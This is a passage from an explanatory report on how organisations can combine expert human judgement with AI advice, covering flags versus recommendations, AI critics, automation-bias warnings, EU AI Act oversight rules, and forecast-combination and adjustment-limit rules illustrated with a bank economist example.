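A traffic light directs people's attention without giving them a conclusion. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared this kind of signal with direct recommendations in an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. At critical moments, the AI showed players the best move in some games, and in others it only marked the moment as critical. In the remaining games, it gave no help.

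Flags and recommended moves both improved play overall. Players who saw a recommended move chose slightly better at the critical moment than those who received only a flag, but they made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed. Expert players got more than 70% of the benefit of a recommendation from a flag alone, while weaker players gained less from flags and often needed to see the move.

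Poulidis and colleagues think being given the answer interrupted players' thinking and reduced their effort. A recommended move could also commit players to a plan they didn't understand. Either problem could affect the economist, who might accept 70% on Monday and have to revise it on Thursday when new wage figures arrive. A flag such as "inflation figures published since your last forecast" would leave the economist to work out the change and remember the reasons for it.

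Flags take more time than recommendations, and they depend on the AI identifying which moments matter. Chess software almost always does this, but a forecasting AI that mistakes an old speech for a new one has no basis for flagging it, and the lack of a flag may reassure the economist. In Taib and colleagues' experiment, experienced NHS readers missed cancers when the AI failed to mark them.

### The AI as critic

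The AI could also criticize the economist's forecast instead of offering its own. The economist then has no number to copy and has to defend the 40%. But a critic can talk someone out of a good forecast as well as a bad one, and a language model can produce a fluent objection to almost anything.

Everett and colleagues' trial offers some support for having AI criticise experts' judgements. Their AI listed where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, and commented on each diagnosis. Doctors gained 7 to 10 points. In the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, which used the same cases, ordinary GPT-4 raised the median score by only two points. Everett and colleagues credit the customised design. However, their AI also supplied its own diagnoses, and only 8% of their doctors had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial, so the criticism may have contributed little to the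 gain.

Jain and colleagues tested something closer to a devil's advocate, showing one group of participants two AI arguments about each sentence, one that it was accurate and one that it was not. The debate neither led people into errors nor helped them, possibly because they ignored it. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which debate helped only when the debaters knew things that the judge did not. That could be true in forecasting, where an AI may have read hundreds of documents that the economist has not.

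An AI critic also has to hold or change its position for good reasons. When Lopez and colleagues staged disagreements between doctors and AI models, some models gave in easily and others hardly changed their positions. If the economist replies "I still think 40%" and the AI agrees at once, the exercise has achieved nothing.

The AI could ask questions without arguing for either side. *Who Does What?* lists guiding questions as one way a language model can support a decision without giving an answer. Before the rate forecast, the AI might ask the economist what evidence would change their mind and when each source was published. The question about dates would help with the misdated speech only if the economist also checked the AI's sources. So far, the evidence for this approach comes mainly from studies of learning, such as the one on the mathematics tutor that gave hints, and not from scored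 forecasts.

Criticism can also damage clients' goodwill towards experts. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people plan their university courses with a simulated human adviser. Every participant ended up with a valid timetable, but in some sessions the adviser first made a mistake that the adviser or an AI then corrected. Participants had less trust in an adviser who had made a mistake and were less willing to use that adviser again, and they did not trust the AI more for correcting the mistake.

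Experts therefore have a sound reason to resist an AI that corrects them in public. The bank can avoid most of this harm by showing the economist the AI's objections before anyone else reads the forecast. Clients who have known an economist for years may also forgive a visible correction more easily than participants who met their adviser once.

### Writing first in planning exercises

Groups that plan together, for example in a scenario exercise, must also choose when to bring in the AI. In a pre-mortem, team members imagine that their plan has failed, and each writes down possible causes before anyone speaks.

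The bank's lending team might imagine that it is the day after the central bank's meeting, rates have not changed, and the bank has lost money on loans priced for a cut. If everyone writes down possible causes before consulting the AI, one person may remember the dissenting vote at the last meeting and another may mention what employers have been telling the bank about wages. The AI can then add causes that nobody listed. If the AI goes first, it can supply 20 plausible causes in seconds, and the team may spend its time ranking them instead of contributing what only its members know.

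None of the experiments above tested a pre-mortem or a scenario exercise, so the evidence for having people write their lists before consulting the AI is indirect. People who consult the same AI can come to share its errors, which would make their lists more alike. The results of Lopez and colleagues suggest that the AI should also write its list without seeing the team's. Ten minutes of silent writing by six people takes an hour of staff time, which is reasonable for a large lending decision but not for a routine forecast.

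### Warnings, training and Article 14

A warning costs much less than a new workflow. Vicente and Matute, in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments in a medical setting on whether warnings limit the influence of a biased AI. In the first, they described the AI's error rate to participants either as its accuracy or as its risk of error. Stressing the risk of error limited the AI's influence more, even though both descriptions give the same information (for example, "right 90% of the time" and "wrong 10% of the time"). The bank could report how often its AI is wrong, rather than how often it is right, at no extra cost.

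Warnings do not reliably stop people from following bad advice. Jain and colleagues told participants in several places that the AI's summaries could mislead and that its ratings could be wrong. Participants who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still became less accurate when it was wrong, and the general warnings did not indicate which answers to doubt.

Training has a similar weakness. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of doctors who had taken a 20-hour AI course. Those given sound advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those whose advice contained planted errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all, so the errors probably did more harm to those who read them than the averages suggest.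 The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override their output. These rules do not apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit checks, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the postponed duties. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

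Even then, Article 14 will not cover most business and economic forecasts. The list of high-risk uses includes an AI's assessment of whether a loan applicant will repay, but not the bank's forecast of interest rates.

Awareness alone is unlikely to be enough for the systems that Article 14 does cover. *A Forensic Science-Based Model* (2025), an article about mental health experts who give evidence in legal cases, argues that experts who know about their biases still have them and need outside structure, such as control over the order in which they see information. The article does not test this claim, but the trained doctors who accepted planted errors are evidence for it. The right to override also does little to help an overseer who has not noticed an error.

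The same amending law softened employers' duty to train staff. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that employers must now take measures to support AI literacy; previously, they had to ensure a sufficient level of it. The people who oversee high-risk systems must still be competent. A course certificate is weak proof of that competence. The bank could get better proof by occasionally giving its economists a practice forecast with a misdated speech and counting how many find it.

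## Tests of rules for combining and limiting human changes

An organisation can also change how much its experts' judgement counts, without trying to make them better reviewers. A bank might average its economist's forecast with the AI's, call in a second economist when the economist and the AI disagree, or limit how far anyone may adjust the AI's forecast. Rules like these can help even if people never learn to tell good AI advice from bad.

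### Half model, half manager

Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, combined managers' forecasts with those of simple statistical models in five business settings. The combined forecasts beat both the managers and the models in all five. On average, they explained 9 percentage points more of the variation in outcomes than the better of the two did alone. Blattberg and Hoch proposed weighting the model and the manager equally as a rule of thumb. Their models used only the figures in a company's database, so managers had plenty of other information to add.

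Averaging also did well when a language model received advice from people. In *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading models of 2023, to forecast 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament. They then showed each model the human participants' median forecast and let it revise its own. They reminded the models that a single forecaster seldom beats a crowd, but that crowds are sometimes wrong.

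Giving the models the human median made their forecasts 17 to 28% more accurate, but averaging each model's first forecast with the human median was more accurate still. Averaging always moves the forecast halfway to the median, whereas the models set the size of each change question by question, as an economist with an AI adviser does.

The advantage of averaging was small, and the researchers had not planned to test it. Their test counted three runs of each model on each question as separate results, although all three depended on the same outcome, so the reported significance overstates the evidence. They compared the average with the models' revised forecasts, not with the human median alone, so the result does not establish complementarity.

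The median forecast of twelve models had a Brier score of 0.20 (lower is better), close to the human crowd's 0.19 but worse than the 0.15 GPT-4 scored alone. Some of GPT-4's lead may be luck, since it was the best of the twelve models and the test had only 31 questions.

### How the weights change as AI improves

An organisation that keeps Brier scores can estimate the best weight for its expert from three numbers. These are the expert's average score H, the AI's average score M, and the average squared gap between their forecasts, D. If the expert gets a weight of w, the combined forecast scores

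wH + (1 − w)M − w(1 − w)D.

The last term is the benefit of disagreement. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) credits this way of splitting up the error to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994). The score is lowest when

w = ½ − (H − M)/(2D).

Suppose an expert scores 0.18 and typically differs from the AI by 20 percentage points, so D is 0.04. The table shows what happens as the AI improves while the typical gap stays the same.

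| AI's score | Best weight on the expert | Score with equal weights | Equal weights compared with the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.18 | Better by 0.02 |
| 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.17 | Better by 0.01 |
| 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.16 | No difference |
| 0.14 | 0 | 0.15 | Worse by 0.01 |

Equal weights make sense when the expert and the AI are about equally accurate, but are harmful when either is much better. Since the best AI systems roughly match top human forecasters, equal weights are a reasonable starting point for a professional with a strong record, but a poor rule for an average expert working with the same AI. In the Kickstarter tournament run by Csaszar and colleagues, adding the best investor made the best AI model's ranking worse. Adding a second strong AI model improved it slightly, though that gain could be chance.

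Tests with prediction markets show the same pattern, with the market price in place of the expert. *ForecastGym* (2026) reports that the average of four language models had a Brier score of 0.219, against 0.176 for the market. A half-and-half blend scored 0.189, and one that gave the models a weight of 0.2 scored 0.179, so both blends did better than the models alone but worse than the market alone. The formula suggests that the best weight for the models was zero.

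A weaker forecaster can still improve a combined forecast if its errors differ enough from those of the stronger one. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system in which several AI agents search for evidence and forecast independently. The paper estimates the best weights for combining the system's forecasts with the market's on two sets of questions.

| Question set | AI alone | Market alone | Best weight on the AI | Blend |
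|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market questions from ForecastBench | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.87 | 0.079 |
| Heavily traded markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.33 | 0.106 |

On the heavily traded markets, the AI was less accurate than the price, but blending the two beat the price alone. On the ForecastBench questions, the blend did slightly worse than the AI alone, because the researchers scored each question with weights estimated from the other questions, and those estimates were imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.42 to 1 for the AI's weight. The best weight for the same AI differed greatly between the two sets, so a bank that copied either one for its own economists would be guessing.

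Averages can also be too cautious. If two forecasters each reach 70% from different evidence, the combined evidence justifies more than 70%. AIA Forecaster corrects for this by multiplying the log odds of the average forecast by about 1.73, which turns 70% into 81%. The correction improved the Brier score of the average of ten AI forecasts from 0.114 to 0.108. It would be risky for an economist and an AI that had relied on the same inflation report, because it would count that report twice.

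### Calling in a second person

Averaging doesn't work for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to remove a mole. For these, Berger and colleagues propose a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree. A dermatologist and an AI assess the same image of the mole, and the dermatologist decides without seeing the AI's answer. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise a second dermatologist decides.

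The researchers compared this procedure with ordinary AI advice on ten datasets. Most of the AI systems were narrow classifiers, and the one that judged headlines was ChatGPT 3.5, a weak model by today's standards.

| Task | People judging | AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (two datasets) | Dermatologists | 80% and 83% |
| Growths seen in colonoscopy (two datasets) | Experienced and less experienced doctors | 79% |
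| Tone of beer and book reviews (two datasets) | Online workers | 84% |
| Fake hotel reviews | Online workers | 87% |
| Deepfake videos | Online participants | 78% |
| True and false news headlines | Members of the public | 52% |
| Rearrest of offenders | Online workers | 67% |

The procedure was more accurate than AI advice in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall. In the 16 comparisons where the AI explained its advice, the procedure did better in 11, about the same in two, and worse in three. Those three were all on fake hotel reviews, which people could barely tell from real ones.

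The gain came from cases where the first person and the AI disagreed. When the AI was right, the second person sided with it 71% of the time, about twice the rate at which people who received its advice switched to its answer. When the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received advice. The procedure did better overall because the AI was right more often than it was wrong.

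The researchers simulated this procedure by taking answers that people had given without AI and calculating what every possible pair of people would have decided. A real second dermatologist who knows that a colleague and an AI disagree might take more care, or might side with the colleague. The procedure also needs a second person in 22 to 49% of cases, so some of its advantage may come from that extra person rather than from keeping the first judgement independent. A fairer comparison would also give advised experts a second opinion when they disagree with the AI.

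The procedure can also outperform AI advice more easily than it can outperform the AI itself. It always gives the same answer as a majority vote of the AI and two people. If all three make errors independently, with each person right a share p of the time and the AI a share a, the procedure's accuracy is p² + 2p(1 − p)a. With people who are right 70% of the time, it improves on the AI only if the AI is less than about 84% accurate. With people who are right 80% of the time, that limit rises to 94%. The real limits are probably lower, because people tended to make mistakes on the same cases as the AI. For the fake hotel reviews, the formula gives an accuracy of about 70%, far below the AI's 87%.

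The choice of second person also matters. For the weakest third of people, a strong tie-breaker produced results 17 points better than AI advice did. A hospital could have junior doctors judge first and bring in senior doctors only when the juniors disagree with the AI. Berger and colleagues tested only yes-or-no answers, but a bank could try something similar with probabilities. It could call in a senior economist only when the first economist and the AI differ by more than 20 points.

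### Limits on changes to a forecast

Many companies will keep letting planners adjust the system forecast, so they need rules for which changes to accept. One option is to bar small changes, which had a poor record in the planning studies that Fahimnia and colleagues review. But the planners in those studies could make changes of any size. With a 10% minimum, someone who wanted to raise a forecast by 4% might raise it by 10% instead, turning a harmless change into a real error. Barring small changes may help mainly by saving time.

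A company can also require a written reason for each change. The forecasting system built by Liao and colleagues is an example of what a useful record might contain, although an AI makes the changes in that system. The AI cannot overwrite the original forecast. For each change, it records the event, the dates affected, the expected direction, the supporting evidence and its confidence. When the sales figures arrive, the system compares them with both the original and revised forecasts, and saves the lesson for similar events. A planner could record the same information in a minute or two. We can't tell from the case studies how much of the value came from the record and how much from knowing the holiday calendar.

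In AIA Forecaster, a supervising AI looks for disagreements among ten forecasts, searches for evidence that would settle them and proposes a new probability. The system uses the proposal only if the supervisor is highly confident, and otherwise keeps the plain average. This procedure improved the Brier score only from 0.1140 to 0.1125. Confidence may be a worse filter for changes made by people, who overrated their own evidence in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues.

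Using a formula to correct planners' known biases has better support. In their analysis of 147,000 forecasts, Fildes and colleagues report that applying a correction to adjusted forecasts improved them. *Coordinating judgmental forecasting* (Pennings, van Dalen and Rook, 2019) describes an experiment in which a weighting scheme that corrected biased inputs reduced bias by 35%.

Records from three manufacturers showed that the most accurate forecast would keep 45% of a planner's increase and nearly all of a cut. If a planner raises a forecast from 100 to 140, a formula based on these figures changes it to 118. If the planner lowers it from 100 to 80, the formula leaves it at about 80. However, planners can learn to beat this rule. Someone who wants 140 can ask for 189, and the company would then need a new formula.

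*Light-touch forecasting* (2025) starts from the same strengths and weaknesses. In its two case studies, which cover more than 3.5 million forecasting decisions, planners were good at choosing the direction of a change and the size of a cut, but poor at judging the size of an increase. The method uses planners' strengths and otherwise involves them as little as possible. It was about as accurate as more traditional methods, and in an online experiment it cut planning time by 38%. The same reduction would cut 80 hours of monthly forecast reviews to about 50, though office meetings may not shrink as easily as an online task. The method assumes that planners get the direction right, but at the retailer in the earlier four-company study, half of all increases went the wrong way.

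A company can use human-guided learning, developed by Brau and colleagues, instead of fixing a limit. The algorithm learns how much weight to give the planners' judgement. In a laboratory experiment and a field study, this was more accurate than letting planners adjust the forecast, correcting their judgement by formula, averaging the human and model forecasts, or feeding the judgement into the model as another input. It was about as accurate as a fifth method, integrative judgement learning, and sometimes more accurate. Because the learned weights depend on past performance, a company would have to recheck them after hiring new planners or replacing its AI.

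### Why a little control helps

Rules that limit experts may make them refuse to use the system. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested a way to avoid this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). Participants could earn money for accurate forecasts, and chose between using their own forecasts and those of an imperfect statistical algorithm. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they forecast more accurately as a result. The size of the permitted change made little difference, which suggests that people wanted some control but not necessarily much.

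Limiting how far an economist can move the AI's probability is useful to an employer because a small change can do only limited harm. If the limit is 5 percentage points and the AI's figure was exactly right, the change adds at most 0.0025 to the expected Brier score. But the limit also restricts how much the economist can help. If the AI forecasts 70% because it misdated a speech, and the right figure is 55%, the economist can lower the forecast only to 65%, which leaves two-thirds of the error.

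The participants also made their forecasts in a short experiment. An economist with 20 years' experience may be less satisfied with being allowed to change a forecast by at most 5 points, particularly after the limit has prevented a correction that turned out to be right.

### Keeping score of each step

The bank needs records to set any of these rules sensibly. For each question, it should save the economist's first estimate (made before seeing the AI's number), the AI's forecast and the final forecast, with the date and the AI version. The next table shows ten invented questions.

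| Question | First estimate | AI | Final | Did it happen? | Brier score, first | Brier score, AI | Brier score, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 70% | 60% | Yes | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 20% | 10% | 10% | No | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 60% | 80% | 80% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 30% | 20% | 20% | No | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 70% | 40% | 60% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
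| 6 | 50% | 30% | 40% | No | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 80% | 90% | 90% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 10% | 20% | 10% | No | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 9 | 60% | 70% | 70% | No | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 30% | 60% | 40% | No | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Average | | | | | 0.149 | 0.153 | 0.124 |

The economist seems to have done very well. The final forecasts beat the AI's by 0.029 and also beat a simple average of the economist's first estimates and the AI's forecasts, which would have scored 0.141. The economist kept the AI's forecast on five questions and gained most from changing it on questions 5 and 10.

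But if the event in question 5 had not happened, the final forecasts would have been worse than the AI's by 0.011, and the best weight on the economist's first estimates would have fallen from 0.55 to below zero. Whether the bank considers its economist useful can therefore depend on a single outcome.

If results kept varying this much, the bank would need about 44 questions for a true gain of 0.029 to be twice the typical chance variation. For a true gain of 0.01, it would need about 370 questions, or seven years at one a week. Metaculus gave its professionals and bots 99 questions in spring 2026, and even those were too few to show which team was better. The margin of error ran from the professionals leading by 4.87 points to the bots leading by 2.37.

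The bank can get an answer sooner by pooling its economists' records, but the pooled result may hide that one economist improves the forecasts while another makes them worse. It should also separate the results by AI version, because an economist who improved the forecasts from last year's system may worsen those from this year's.

### What the rules cost

Experts may feel sidelined when a formula changes their forecasts. A planner who asks for an increase of 40 units and sees the formula cut it to 18 may stop calling customers to ask what they plan to order. The company would then lose the private information that justified involving the planner. Showing planners how the formula has performed might help, and so might leaving them some control, as in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues.

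Combining forecasts by rule also makes responsibility less clear. If an economist forecasts 40% and an AI 70%, nobody has argued for the average of 55%, and the economist can blame the rule if the forecast turns out badly. The hybrid confirmation tree has an advantage because at least one person has always chosen the final answer. A demand-planning handbook published by Manning recommends tracking forecast value added so that everyone who changes a forecast is accountable for the result, but warns that the figure doesn't explain why some people fail to add value.

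The most serious drawback is that a rule can block the rare change that matters most. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* notes that predictive models do poorly when uncertainty is high or data are scarce, and are slow to reflect changing conditions. Suppose a factory's largest customer closes, and a planner wants to cut a forecast from 110 units to 60. A 10% limit allows a cut only to 99. If the factory then sells 60, the limit has added 39 units of error. If the limit also prevents an average of 0.3 units of error on each of 100 ordinary forecasts, it prevents 30 units in total, which is less than the error it added by blocking that one change.

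A company can reduce this risk by letting planners exceed the limit if they name the event, attach the evidence and sign the change. Planners might then call every change an emergency, so the company should score the exceptions separately and count how many each person uses. It should judge the exceptions over several years, because a planner may make only one or two vital changes in that time.
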